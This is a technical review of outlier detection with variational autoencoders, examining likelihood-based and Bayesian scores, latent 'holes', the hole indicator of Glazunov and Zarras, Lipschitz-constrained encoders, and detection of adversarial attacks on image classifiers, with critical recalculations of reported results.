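| Inliers | Outliers | Average likelihood | Typicality | WAIC | Disagreement | Entropy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 40.43 | 40.51 | 59.53 | 96.44 | 97.97 | 99.64 |
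| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 99.98 | 99.98 | 99.99 | 98.95 | 99.42 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 59.73 | 63.73 | 61.15 | 81.16 | 84.76 | 89.98 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 58.65 | 44.63 | 64.46 | 85.20 | 87.80 | 93.29 |

The three scores that measure only spread work whichever dataset supplies the inliers, while the others do well only with MNIST as inliers. For colour images, the likelihood gives different results from most earlier tests. It is slightly better than chance with CIFAR-10 as inliers, where the VAE of Wang and colleagues reached only 9%, but poor with SVHN as inliers, where flows do very well.

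The choice of decoder distribution may contribute to the greater variation for outliers. Glazunov used a Bernoulli distribution, which treats a pixel's brightness as the outcome of a coin toss. The log-likelihood can then be as high as 0 for a black or white pixel, but no higher than −0.69 for a mid-grey one, however well the decoder reproduces it. An image's likelihood therefore depends partly on how much grey it contains.

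The method of sampling weights matters a great deal for the standard deviation:

| Inliers | Outliers | Bayes by Backprop | SGHMC | SWAG | Entropy with SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 99.64 | 99.56 | 19.90 | 82.50 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 99.99 | 99.91 | 80.37 | 95.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.98 | 92.52 | 71.26 | 76.51 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 93.29 | 94.70 | 59.31 | 80.01 |

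Glazunov and Zarras conclude that SWAG gives worse results but is still usable as a simple baseline. A more serious problem, shown in the first two rows, is that under SWAG clothing images usually had a larger standard deviation than digits, whichever of the two the model had learned. With clothes as inliers, an AUROC of 19.90% means that the clothing image had the larger standard deviation in about 80% of all pairs of one clothing image and one digit. With digits as inliers, the share was also about 80%.

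A possible reason is that SWAG sometimes draws very poor decoders. These decoders raise the standard deviation, especially for images that are hard to reproduce. They get almost no weight in the entropy score, which performed better.

The outliers in all these tests come from a different dataset than the normal inputs. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato also tested near outliers by training on eight of the ten Fashion-MNIST classes and treating the other two as outliers. Averaged over five splits, the disagreement score reached 69.3%, compared with 56.5% for plain likelihood. On clothes against digits, the same model reached 90.4%. Also sampling the encoder's weights raised the clothes-against-digits result to 92.1% but lowered the near-outlier result to 68.3%.

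They also scored latent codes directly, by decoding each code into several images and averaging the disagreement. This score outperformed both the distance from the prior's shell and the density of the aggregated posterior. But the test codes came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100, so nearly all of them lay far from any code that the prior would produce. Because there were no true labels, they used an ensemble of classifiers to rate how novel the decoded images were and called the less novel half inliers. The result shows that the score matches the classifiers' ratings for remote codes, but it does not show that the score finds outliers near the data.

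### Why WAIC fails

For SVHN against CIFAR-10, WAIC reached 64.46% with Bayes by Backprop, 62.17% with SGHMC and 62.84% with SWAG. Glazunov and Zarras explain that likelihoods differ far more between images than between models for a single image. WAIC adds the two kinds of variation, so the variation between images can hide the variation between models. They expect this problem to be worse for more complex training data, and report that likelihoods for Fashion-MNIST varied at least twice as widely as those for MNIST.

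The formula also has a problem of scale. Doubling every log-likelihood doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the balance between the two depends on things like the number of pixels. If the mean dominates, WAIC inherits the faults of plain likelihood. If the variance dominates, WAIC ranks images exactly as the standard deviation does. That appears to have happened with SWAG on both MNIST pairs, where the two scores have the same AUROC to two decimal places. (It also suggests that the experiments used log-likelihoods, although the formula for WAIC in the paper omits the logarithms.)

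WAIC can fail even when the models are trained separately. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato computed it from five independent VAEs and got 29.3% for SVHN against CIFAR-10, compared with 57.4% for plain likelihood. Subtracting the variance should have helped if the models disagreed more about outliers. The drop suggests that they often disagreed more about inliers, so separately trained models may not reliably agree on familiar data.

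### Removing the weight sampling

A Bayesian VAE's likelihood estimates vary because each one uses a different decoder and a fresh random sample of latent codes, which the model needs to estimate p(x) by importance sampling. Glazunov tested whether using different decoders was necessary. He trained one ordinary VAE, estimated the likelihood of each image repeatedly with the same weights, and computed the same scores. For comparison, he trained a Bayesian VAE with Bayes by Backprop in all its layers. The table gives the results for the standard deviation.

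| Inliers | Outliers | Measure | Bayesian VAE | Ordinary VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | AUROC | 99.76 | 99.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | AUROC | 90.88 | 93.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | FPR80 | 11.72 | 11.36 |

The ordinary VAE does at least as well. With clothes as inliers and digits as outliers, it reached 99.68% with the standard deviation, 98.18% with entropy and 96.83% with disagreement, while WAIC reached 64.07% and average likelihood 46.72%. These figures are close to those for 200 sampled decoders, even though the ordinary VAE has only one decoder and so no disagreement between decoders. A developer can therefore use the score without the longer training that Bayes by Backprop and SGHMC require.

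Glazunov concludes that Bayesian inference over the weights is not essential for this kind of detection. The result shows that detection works without disagreement between sampled decoders, though they may still disagree on outliers. The reverse experiment would keep the sampled decoders and use enough codes per estimate to almost eliminate the noise from the codes. Any remaining spread would come from the weights, and its AUROC would directly test the original explanation. The SWAG results already show that adding variation from the weights can make detection worse.

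### What makes the estimates vary

The importance-sampling formula offers a simpler explanation of the spread. Each code z contributes a ratio to the estimate, and by Bayes' rule this ratio can be rewritten:

p(x|z) p(z) / q(z|x) = p(x) · p(z|x) / q(z|x)

If the encoder's posterior q(z|x) equals the true posterior p(z|x), the last fraction is 1 for every code. Each ratio is then exactly p(x), so repeated estimates do not vary. They vary only to the extent that the encoder is wrong about which codes explain the image. This error tends to be larger on outliers. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato warn that a single encoder gives confident but wrong posteriors for such inputs.

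The logarithm of every estimate for an input x includes the same constant, log p(x), which doesn't change the standard deviation. This is why the score is less affected by the high likelihood of simple images. Likelihood regret relies on the same cancellation, and both scores should miss an outlier if the encoder happens to produce a good posterior for it.

For example, suppose the latent space has one dimension, log p(x|z) falls by 5(z − c)² as z moves away from the best code c, and the encoder samples codes with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the samples are centred on c, log p(x|z) has a standard deviation of about 0.6. If they are centred 2 units away, where log p(x|z) changes faster with z, the standard deviation is about 6.0, even though the decoder is the same.

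### Splitting the variation into parts

Glazunov looked for the source of the variation by splitting the estimate into three terms:

log p(x) ≈ (1/N) Σ_i [ log p(x|z_i) + log p(z_i) − log q(z_i|x) ]

He measured the standard deviation of each term with clothes as inliers and digits as outliers. The decoder term, log p(x|z), varied by far the most, and it varied more for outliers than for inliers. The scale on his plot runs to 40 for this term, compared with 7 for the encoder term and 3 for the prior term. He reports the same pattern for all the datasets and models he considered.

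This is the formula with the misplaced logarithm, which estimates the ELBO, not log p(x). Bad codes lower the ELBO estimate more. Suppose two codes have log-ratios of −60 and −90. If the worse one falls to −120, the correct estimate of log p(x) stays at about −60.7, but the average of the logarithms drops from −75 to −90. The split therefore describes the variation of an ELBO estimate, in which bad codes count as much as good ones. It matches the variation of the likelihood estimate only if each estimate uses a single code.

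Moving the logarithm would not be enough to make the split valid, because all three terms depend on the same code and can cancel. In the one-dimensional example, if c is 0 and the encoder's variance is 1/11, the encoder gives the exact posterior under a standard normal prior. The decoder, prior and encoder terms then have standard deviations of 0.64, 0.06 and 0.71, but their sum has a standard deviation of zero.

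The variation in the encoder term also can't show whether the encoder is at fault. Since z = μ + σε, the random part of log q(z|x) is −½ Σ ε², which doesn't depend on the input. With m latent dimensions, its standard deviation is √(m/2) for inliers and outliers alike, or about 2.2 for the ten dimensions used with Fashion-MNIST. Glazunov infers from the encoder term's small variation that the decoder is mostly responsible for the variation in the estimates. But the encoder term would vary just as little if the encoder had placed its distribution over z in entirely the wrong region, and the mistake would then appear in the decoder term.

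The finding that log p(x|z) varies more for outliers does not depend on the faulty formula. It is enough to motivate the hole indicator, which keeps only the log p(x|z) term, but it can't show whether the extra variation comes from an unstable decoder or a misplaced code.

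## What are latent holes, and how does the hole indicator detect inputs that fall in them?

Glazunov and Zarras (2023), in *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation*, attribute the extra variation in log p(x|z) to holes in the latent space. They argue that an encoder tends to place outliers in regions that the training images left empty, where the decoder is unreliable. They also constrain the encoder so that it has few other places to put outliers. Researchers have defined holes in two ways, and whether the evidence supports this explanation depends on which definition is used.

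### Holes as empty regions

Holes are hard to avoid with some kinds of data. For example, photographs of an object on a turntable form a closed loop, because the object looks the same again after a full turn, whereas a standard normal prior concentrates its probability in one solid blob. Falorsi, de Haan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explorations in Homeomorphic Variational Auto-Encoding* that a continuous encoder cannot give each such image its own code without leaving holes of low density.

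A VAE may arrange its codes in a ring around the origin, as *Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology* (2026) describes. Giving the KL term more weight eventually makes the ring collapse, while removing the term leads to overfitting. Suppose the latent space has two dimensions and every training code lies at least 1 unit from the origin. The prior puts 39% of its probability within that distance, where there are no training codes.

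Xu, Cheung and Cao (2019), in *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, measure such gaps with the aggregated posterior, the average of the posteriors over all n training inputs:

q(z) = (1/n) Σ_i q(z|x_i)

A code with a high value of −log q(z) lies in a vacant region. The decoder is trained only on codes from the aggregated posterior, so it may not generalise to codes from elsewhere. Glazunov and Zarras also require a hole to have relatively high density under the prior, which excludes the empty space far from the origin.

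Xu and colleagues tested the idea on a VAE trained on restaurant reviews. One latent coordinate tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When they changed this coordinate enough to reverse the sentiment, the codes moved into regions of lower density, and the decoder produced sentences unrelated to the original review.

In a topological analysis, they found that the dense part of the aggregated posterior formed one connected piece for a VAE trained on images, but many separate pieces for one trained on text. This suggests that vacancy is a milder problem for images, which are the only data Glazunov and Zarras use, although a connected region can still surround a hole, as a ring does.

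### Holes as jumps

Falorsi and colleagues use a different measure, based on distances. They take a series of inputs in which each x_i is close to the next and compute how far apart the encoder f puts their codes:

L_i = d(f(x_{i+1}), f(x_i)) / d(x_{i+1}, x_i)

They call a path discontinuous if its largest ratio is more than ten times the 90th percentile of the ratios. If nine-tenths of the ratios are at most 2, for example, a ratio above 20 counts as a jump. *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them* (2023) instead reports the largest ratio divided by the 90th percentile, which also shows how large the jump is.

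Falorsi and colleagues tested this measure on artificial data generated by rotations in three dimensions. An autoencoder with three ordinary latent dimensions produced a jump on every path, while one with a latent space designed to match the structure of rotations produced none.

Glazunov and Zarras apply the idea in the opposite direction. They say that a hole exists where two nearby codes decode to distant images, so they are concerned with this ratio for the decoder g:

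d(g(z), g(z′)) / d(z, z′)

A jump in the encoder does not imply one in the decoder. An encoder could cut the loop of turntable photographs at 0° and lay it out along a line. The photographs at 1° and 359° would then have distant codes even though they look almost the same. But a decoder could still reproduce the photographs, with its output changing smoothly along the line.

The definitions also differ in that changing the latent coordinates can change the distance ratio but not the ratio of the prior to the aggregated posterior, because a ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the coordinates. Halving all latent distances doubles the distance ratio, and stretching the space around a jump can make the jump disappear.

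### Are empty regions and jumps the same thing?

Glazunov and Zarras connect the two definitions using a result from *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation* (Li, Peng and Lin, 2021). Under this result, the distance ratio flags every code that the aggregated-posterior score flags. It may also flag codes that the score does not.

However, Li and colleagues' version of the aggregated-posterior score does not measure vacancy. It averages the log densities, whereas Xu and colleagues take the logarithm of the average density. Suppose two training images have codes at −1 and 1, and both posteriors have a standard deviation of 0.1. A good vacancy score should be high at 0, in the middle of the gap, and low at 1.

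| Score | At 0, in the gap | At 1, on a training code |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the logarithm of the average density | 48.6 | −0.7 |
| Average of minus the logarithms | 48.6 | 98.6 |

With averaged logarithms, the training code scores as emptier than the gap. For posteriors of equal width, this score is the squared distance from the centre of all the codes, rescaled and shifted by a constant. If the codes form a ring, the score would therefore be lowest in the middle, where the hole is.

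The result also can't hold for every decoder. A linear decoder stretches every step in a given direction by the same factor, so no ratio along a straight path stands out. The density of the training codes still varies along that path, and a density-based score can flag some of the codes on it. A region can therefore be empty without a jump.

Li and colleagues found evidence that jumps can also occur without empty regions. They trained five kinds of text VAE on four datasets and searched for jumps in the decoder. They found over 200 holes along 85 paths in one cube around a few training codes. The cube's sides were about 0.1 long, in a latent space more than 5 units wide.

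They then checked whether these holes were vacant by measuring the perplexity of the decoded sentences, which is lower when a language model assigns the text a higher probability. For a standard VAE trained on Yelp reviews, the average perplexity was 428 for codes in holes and 386 for nearby codes outside them, compared with 18,241 for an untrained decoder. The codes in holes gave slightly worse sentences, but the decoder had clearly learned something about those regions.

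Li and colleagues left images for future work. If image decoders also have many jumps close to the training codes, a jump near an input's code is weak evidence that the input is an outlier.

### Squeezing the codes together

A VAE can place an outlier almost anywhere in its latent space. Glazunov and Zarras trained VAEs with ten latent dimensions and recorded the largest coordinate of each input's posterior mean. With MNIST as inliers, some outliers reached about seven standard deviations of the prior, while with Fashion-MNIST the maximum was about four. Other outliers stayed close to the inliers.

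Glazunov and Zarras therefore force all codes into a bounded region. They argue that if the prior has a high density in this region, the only space left for outliers is in the holes. However, an encoder can still give an outlier the same code as an inlier, and squeezing both into a smaller region could make this more likely. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether outliers fall in the holes.

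One way to bound the codes is to use a sphere as the latent space. The prior can then be uniform over the sphere's finite surface, and the posterior is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a normal distribution centered at a point on the sphere. Glazunov and Zarras used this design only in small latent spaces, because the surface area of a unit sphere peaks at about seven dimensions and is close to zero above twenty.

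For larger latent spaces, they limit the encoder's Lipschitz constant M. An encoder f with this constant satisfies

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ M ‖x − y‖

for any two images x and y. If no two images are more than R apart, no two posterior means can be more than MR apart. They scale the pixels to lie between 0 and 1 and measure the distance between two images by the pixel that differs most, which makes R equal to 1.

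To choose M, they start from the radius √m of the shell where most prior samples lie, add 2 to allow for its width, and round:

M = round(√m + 2)

This gives 5 for m = 10 and 10 for m = 70. Each of the network's K layers gets a constant of M^(1/K), so the constants multiply to M. For three layers and M = 5, each layer can stretch distances by a factor of at most 1.71. The layers use GroupSort, an activation function that sorts small groups of values and so does not shrink the gradients. With common activation functions, a network limited in this way cannot approximate some simple functions.

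The bound is much looser than it looks from the formula, because it combines two kinds of distance. The theorem limits the difference in each coordinate, while √m is a distance over all coordinates. In ten dimensions, two codes can differ by 5 in every coordinate, which puts them 15.8 apart, or five times the shell's radius. In 70 dimensions, the greatest distance the bound allows is ten times the radius.

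The bound may therefore do little to squeeze inliers and outliers together. The algorithm in Glazunov and Zarras's supplement has no bias terms, so an all-black image maps to the origin and every coordinate of every mean lies between −5 and 5 when M = 5. That range is wider than the four standard deviations that their unconstrained Fashion-MNIST model reached. Their plots showing inliers and outliers squeezed together come from models with M = 1, not from those in the main comparison.

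### Is there a flaw in the standard VAE?

Glazunov and Zarras also give a theoretical reason for the bound. The universal approximation theorem states that a neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired on a compact set (in ordinary coordinates, a closed and bounded set). Images with pixels between 0 and 1 form a compact set, and a continuous encoder maps them to another compact set, so their codes are bounded. But a standard normal prior gives positive density to codes at any distance from the origin. Glazunov and Zarras call this mismatch a theoretical flaw in the VAE.

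Bounded means are compatible with an unbounded prior because the encoder returns the mean and standard deviation of a distribution, not a code. Each Gaussian posterior has positive density everywhere, just like the prior, even though its mean is bounded. In the extreme case where every posterior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the means occupy a single point and the aggregated posterior matches the prior exactly, although such a model would be useless for reconstruction.

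The decoder is slightly more of a concern because its input space is unbounded, and the theorem doesn't apply to unbounded spaces. The difference is negligible in practice, since in ten dimensions only about four prior samples in ten million lie more than 7 units from the origin, and the theorem applies within that distance. The latent space is still unbounded with the Lipschitz encoder, because the model keeps its normal prior and normal posteriors, and only the spherical latent space is bounded.

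This is separate from the mismatch that Falorsi and colleagues describe, which concerns the shape of the data. Limiting the size of the region does not change its shape from a blob to a loop.

### The hole indicator

To score an input x, the method encodes it once, draws N codes z_i from the posterior q(z|x), and runs the decoder on each code to get log p(x|z_i). The hole indicator is the sample standard deviation of these values:

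H(x) = √( Σ_i (log p(x|z_i) − mean)² / (N − 1) )

Two made-up inputs with five codes each show how it works:

| | log p(x\|z) for five codes | Mean | Hole indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | −80.1, −79.6, −80.4, −79.9, −80.0 | −80.0 | 0.29 |
| Input B | −60, −85, −52, −100, −68 | −73.0 | 19.4 |

Input B has the higher mean, so a score based on the average log-likelihood would rank it as more normal, while the hole indicator ranks it as far more abnormal. With only five codes, random variation makes the standard deviation uncertain by about a third, but that hardly matters when two inputs differ this much.

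Glazunov and Zarras prefer this score to earlier ways of finding holes because it doesn't require searching the latent space or calculating the aggregated posterior. The posterior gives a set of nearby codes for the input, and the spread of the log-likelihoods is meant to show how far apart the decoder maps those codes.

### What the indicator measures

A short derivation shows what makes the score large. Each code is z = μ + σε, where the noise ε has variance 1 in every dimension. If the posterior is narrow, log p(x|z) changes almost linearly across it:

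log p(x|z) ≈ log p(x|μ) + Σ_j g_j σ_j ε_j

Here g_j is the derivative of log p(x|z) with respect to latent coordinate j, taken at μ. The noise terms are independent, so their variances add up:

H(x)² ≈ Σ_j σ_j² g_j²

The squared score is therefore the sum, over the latent dimensions, of the squared posterior width times the squared gradient. For a decoder g(z) that adds normal noise with variance s² to each pixel, log p(x|z) is −‖x − g(z)‖² / 2s² plus a constant. Its derivative is

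g_j = J_j · (x − g(μ)) / s²

where J_j is the change in the decoded image per unit change in coordinate j, and x − g(μ) is the reconstruction residual, the part of the image that the decoder failed to reproduce. A Bernoulli decoder gives the same structure, with the residual multiplied by the derivatives of the raw outputs from which the decoder computes its pixel probabilities.

A high score thus requires a posterior with some width, a decoder that responds to changes in the code, and a residual that such changes could reduce or increase. The score is zero to first order if the residual is zero, however steep the decoder is, and close to zero if changes in the code cannot affect the residual, however large it is.

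The score depends mostly on how far the encoder's code is from the best code for the input. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where log p(x|z) follows a parabola, placing the codes 2 units from the best one raised the standard deviation from about 0.6 to 6.0. The approximation also gives 6.0, by multiplying a gradient of 20 by a posterior width of 0.3.

This example has no hole of either kind. A linear decoder produces exactly this curve, so nearby codes never decode to distant images. The misplaced code could also lie in the middle of the training codes. The score is ten times higher only because the encoder produced a poor code. Likelihood regret, the improvement a new search for the posterior can achieve, detects the same kind of error.

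The indicator can also miss a jump in the decoder's output. Suppose an image has a single pixel of brightness 0.5, and two nearby codes decode to 0.2 and 0.8. Both are off by 0.3, so under Gaussian noise they give the image the same likelihood, and the standard deviation is zero. The indicator misses the jump because it measures changes in the input's likelihood, not the distance between the decoded images.

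The hole indicator has one clear advantage over scores based on latent distance, which is that it stays the same if a developer relabels every code by an invertible map and adjusts the encoder and decoder to match. Each sampled code still decodes to the same image, so the values of log p(x|z_i) and their standard deviation don't change. In the approximation, doubling a coordinate doubles σ_j and halves g_j, so their product stays the same. A VAE newly trained in the new coordinates could still have different posteriors, because its encoder would be restricted to normal distributions in those coordinates.

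### Results on outliers

Glazunov and Zarras compared the hole indicator on Lipschitz VAEs with scores from ordinary and Bayesian VAEs. The table gives AUROC in percent, with the inliers named first. The second-to-last score is the standard deviation of the likelihood estimates.

| Model | Score | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | CIFAR-10, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | Likelihood | 99.99 | 54.03 | 61.08 |
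| Ordinary VAE | Input complexity | 0.00 | 99.17 | 95.87 |
| Ordinary VAE | Typicality | 100.00 | 53.81 | 59.75 |
| Bayesian VAE | WAIC | 99.99 | 59.53 | 61.15 |
| Bayesian VAE | Disagreement | 98.95 | 96.44 | 81.16 |
| Bayesian VAE | Entropy | 99.42 | 97.97 | 84.76 |
| Lipschitz VAE | Standard deviation | 99.78 | 99.21 | 86.40 |
| Lipschitz VAE | Hole indicator | 99.87 | 99.69 | 91.76 |

The hole indicator is the only score above 90% on all three pairs, which is why Glazunov and Zarras call it the most robust. Its result with clothes as inliers and digits as outliers also shows that it measures more than reconstruction quality, because plain likelihood is close to chance on that pair.

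The AUROC of 0.00 for input complexity means that every outlier scored lower than every inlier. The score separated the two groups perfectly but in the wrong direction. Reversing the score would correct this result but reduce the second from 99.17% to 0.83%.

A possible reason is a mismatch of scale between the two terms of input complexity, which subtracts an image's compressed size from its negative log-likelihood. The Bernoulli decoder that Glazunov and Zarras used in 2022 treats each pixel as either black or white, while the compressed file stores its exact shade of grey. If the compressed size dominates, the score flags images that compress well. Digits compress better than clothes, and house numbers better than photographs of animals and vehicles, which would explain all three results.

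The input complexity figures also appear to come from a tiny test. Eleven inliers and eleven outliers form 121 pairs, and the AUROCs of 99.17% and 95.87% equal 120/121 and 116/121. The FPR80 of 9.09% on CIFAR-10 is one inlier in eleven. The AUPRC of 32.91% on the first dataset pair matches the lowest value possible with eleven of each, whereas the minimum with thousands of images would be about 30.7%. With so few images, an AUROC near 96% has a standard error of over 4 points, so input complexity's apparent lead over the hole indicator on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that it detects outliers better.

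The comparison includes three scores from the 2022 paper by Glazunov and Zarras but omits the best one, the standard deviation of log-likelihoods across sampled decoders. That score did about as well as the hole indicator on all three pairs, as did the standard deviation of repeated estimates from a single ordinary VAE in Glazunov's thesis. The hole indicator on a Lipschitz VAE therefore does only about as well as simpler alternatives on these pairs.

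The table also has no result for the hole indicator on an ordinary VAE, so it doesn't show whether the score or the constrained encoder is responsible for the results. The networks also differ in their layers, which are fully connected in the Lipschitz VAEs and convolutional in the ordinary ones. One passage in the paper and thesis assigns the constants 5 and 10 to the decoder instead of the encoder. This is probably a mistake, since the formula comes from a bound on the encoder's output, but it matters because limiting the decoder has its own effect on the score.

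Glazunov and Zarras say that the good result for the other standard-deviation score agrees with their theory. They use a formula that splits a pixel's variance under the whole model into its average variance within each code and the variance of its mean across codes. But this formula describes the images the model generates, so its value is the same whichever input the detector is testing. It therefore cannot explain why one input scores higher than another.

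### Holes on a sphere

The most direct evidence that outliers fall in holes comes from a small experiment by Glazunov and Zarras. They trained a VAE with a spherical latent space on only two MNIST digits, 0 and 1, and plotted the posterior means on a sphere. The two digits formed separate clusters with a gap between them. When the model encoded images of the digit 9, which it was not trained on, the codes landed densely in the gap.

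The outliers in this plot lie in an empty region, since the prior is uniform over the sphere and almost no training codes lie there. But the plot shows only one kind of outlier, and with only two clusters of inliers, most of the sphere may be empty. A 9 has a loop like a 0 and a stroke like a 1, so an encoder that interpolates smoothly would put it between them. With ten classes in ten dimensions, an outlier's position is much harder to predict.

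The table gives the AUROC for detection in percent, averaged over ten runs. The model in the last row uses a sphere with one more dimension.

| Inliers | Outliers | Likelihood, ordinary VAE | Likelihood, spherical VAE | Hole indicator, spherical VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1 | Other digits | 96.84 | 97.07 | 89.05 |
| Digits 0 and 1 | Fashion-MNIST | 99.85 | 99.85 | 94.54 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 45.13 | 45.25 | 87.37 |

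Plain likelihood beats the hole indicator on the other digits by almost 8 points. It also has a lower FPR80, at 4.43% on the ordinary VAE against 16.1% for the hole indicator. The hole indicator has a higher AUPRC, at 99.38% against 98.50%, but AUPRC depends on the mix of normal inputs and outliers in the test set, which may not have been the same for both scores.

The other digits are the only near outliers in these experiments, and the test uses the same model whose outliers visibly fall in a hole. This case should favour the indicator if holes make detection possible. The paper still presents the result as strong support for the hypothesis, and its main text reports the 89.05% without the higher baseline, which appears only in the supplement. The hole indicator's real advantage is with clothes as inliers and digits as outliers, where likelihood does worse than chance.

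### Brightening the images

To test whether bounding the codes matters, Glazunov and Zarras multiplied the pixel values of the images by increasing factors and applied the hole indicator to an ordinary VAE and a Lipschitz VAE. They report these results in percent:

| Brightness | Ordinary VAE | Lipschitz VAE |
|---|---|---|
| ×1, ×3 and ×5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ×7 | 99.69 | 99.48 |
| ×9 | 53.40 | 99.36 |
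| ×11 | 0.00 | 95.32 |
| ×13 | 0.00 | 99.48 |
| ×15 | 0.03 | 95.70 |

They conclude that the bound keeps outliers detectable when an ordinary VAE would miss them. The derivation suggests that the ordinary VAE may fail because very bright inputs push the code so far out that the decoder's output no longer changes or the encoder returns an extremely narrow posterior. In either case, the log-likelihood hardly varies between codes, and the outliers score lower than the inliers.

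But the first row shows that the ordinary VAE detects the unaltered images perfectly. The difference appears only at nine times the normal brightness, when pixel values can reach 9 instead of staying between 0 and 1. A simple check of the pixel range would reject these invalid images. They also lie outside the compact set that the bound assumes. An input at fifteen times normal brightness can move the Lipschitz encoder's output up to fifteen times as far as the stated limit. The experiment therefore shows that a Lipschitz encoder behaves better on extreme inputs, but not that squeezing helps detect ordinary outliers.

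### Smoothing the decoder

In the other ablation, Glazunov and Zarras tried to remove the holes to see whether detection got worse. They trained six VAEs on Fashion-MNIST. The encoders all had a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the decoders had constants of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10. A small decoder constant forces nearby codes to decode to similar images. The outliers were MNIST digits, KMNIST characters, near-white images and near-black images.

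The AUROC of the hole indicator fell as the decoder became smoother. Glazunov and Zarras take this as confirmation that outliers land in holes, since smoothing affects every hole in the latent space. Unchanged detection would have been a problem for their hypothesis.

However, the derivation implies lower scores whether or not there are holes. The gradient of log p(x|z) contains the decoder's slope, so limiting the slope tends to reduce the score for every input, including those whose codes lie among the training codes. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it falls only if the scores of inliers and outliers also become harder to tell apart.

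Smoothing can cause that too, by making the VAE a worse model of its own training data. When both constants are 1, the posterior means differ by at most 1 in each coordinate, and two images in which the same pixel is black in one and white in the other need codes a full unit apart. At most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 codes in ten dimensions can be that far apart, but Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training images. The decoder has to blur many of them together, so the inliers have larger residuals and look more like outliers. With a decoder constant of 5, the codes need to be only 0.2 apart, which leaves room for about 60 million. One would therefore expect AUROC to increase with the decoder constant because of the model's capacity alone.

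The experiment also concerns only one of the two definitions of a hole. A smoother decoder has smaller jumps, but it doesn't fill empty regions, because the encoder determines where the training codes lie. Retraining may move the codes, but Glazunov and Zarras do not report whether it made the empty regions smaller.

A direct test of whether outliers fall in holes would compute the density of the aggregated posterior at each input's code, without using the decoder, as Xu and colleagues did for text. If outliers do fall in holes, this density should be lower for them than for new inliers, even where the prior density is the same. Glazunov and Zarras avoid the calculation as computationally demanding, but for Fashion-MNIST it would mean evaluating 60,000 ten-dimensional normal densities per code, which a graphics processor can do quickly. They could then check whether inputs with lower densities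 also have higher hole indicators, and whether that remains true among inputs with equally large reconstruction residuals.

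## Do adversarial examples fall into latent holes, and can they be told apart from outliers?

In chapter 5 of his thesis, Glazunov extends the hole explanation from outliers to attacks. He wants a VAE to filter inputs to a classifier trained on the same data, without access to the classifier's weights. The filter should reject abnormal inputs and report attacks on the system. In *Propositions accompanying the dissertation Towards Robust Deep Learning*, Glazunov writes that holes enable a VAE to deal with both outliers and attacks, although researchers often consider them undesirable.

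The evidence for this comes from the thesis alone. The chapter is based on an article "to be submitted" to *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, but his publication list doesn't include it. On 4 February 2026, it was also missing from dblp's *Apostolis Zarras*, an online bibliography of the co-author of his two earlier VAE papers.

### The four attacks

Three of the attacks target a classifier. Glazunov ran them against the default classifier in CleverHans, a software library of attacks, then gave the altered images to a separately trained VAE.

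- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates how the classifier's error depends on each pixel. It then shifts every pixel by the same amount, up or down, in the direction that increases the error. It is fast because it takes a single step, but it changes much more of the image than necessary.
- The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack searches for the smallest total change that produces the wrong label.
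- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) finds the pixels with the most influence on the classifier's output and alters only those. It stops when the label changes or when it reaches a set limit.

The CW and JSMA attacks had to produce a particular wrong label on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but any wrong label was enough on SVHN, which usually takes a smaller change to the image.

The fourth attack is the encoder attack, which displaces the posterior as far as a small change to the image allows. Glazunov measures the displacement by the KL divergence between the original and the new posterior, taken in both directions. If the two posteriors have the same widths, the sum of the two divergences is

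Σ_j (Δμ_j / σ_j)²

where Δμ_j is the change in the mean for latent dimension j. A shift of 0.5 adds 25 to this sum if σ_j is 0.1, but only 1 if σ_j is 0.5. The attack therefore has most to gain in the dimensions where the encoder is most precise.

Glazunov again limits the encoder's Lipschitz constant, partly to weaken this attack. With a constant of 5 and pixel changes of at most 0.1, each coordinate of the mean can move by at most 0.5. In ten dimensions, the mean as a whole can still move by up to about 1.6, half the typical distance of a prior sample from the origin.

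### How well the hole indicator detects attacks

The table gives the hole indicator's AUROC in percent, with FPR80 in brackets.

| Inliers | FGSM | CW | JSMA | Encoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.00 (0.00) | 92.24 (11.72) | 93.01 (10.16) | 97.89 (9.06) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 96.49 (5.47) | 95.01 (10.94) | 83.97 (16.66) | 93.40 (9.10) |
| SVHN | 86.74 (24.13) | 77.35 (56.21) | 82.75 (17.28) | not tested |

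In another test, using only the digits 0 and 1, the AUROC for encoder attacks was 99.98%. The indicator clearly responds to all four attacks, but it would be a poor filter on SVHN. If attacks are the positive class, catching four out of five CW attacks on SVHN would mean rejecting more than half of normal images.

Some of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. Most of the FPR80 figures for classifier attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are multiples of 1/128 (11.72% is 15/128, for example), which suggests that each test used only 128 normal images. If each test also used 128 attacked images, an AUROC of 92% would have a standard error of almost 2 points, so the results for CW and JSMA on MNIST are effectively the same.

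The perfect result for FGSM on MNIST also needs a caveat, because the attack may be easy to detect. Glazunov gives its strength as 3, although he scales pixels to lie between 0 and 1. A change of 3 would push every affected pixel far out of range, and cutting the values back to that range would leave a black-and-white pattern with little trace of the digit. The figure is probably a misprint for 0.3, which he uses in later tests. Even at 0.3, the attack can turn much of a digit's black background grey, so a program that only counted grey pixels might detect it.

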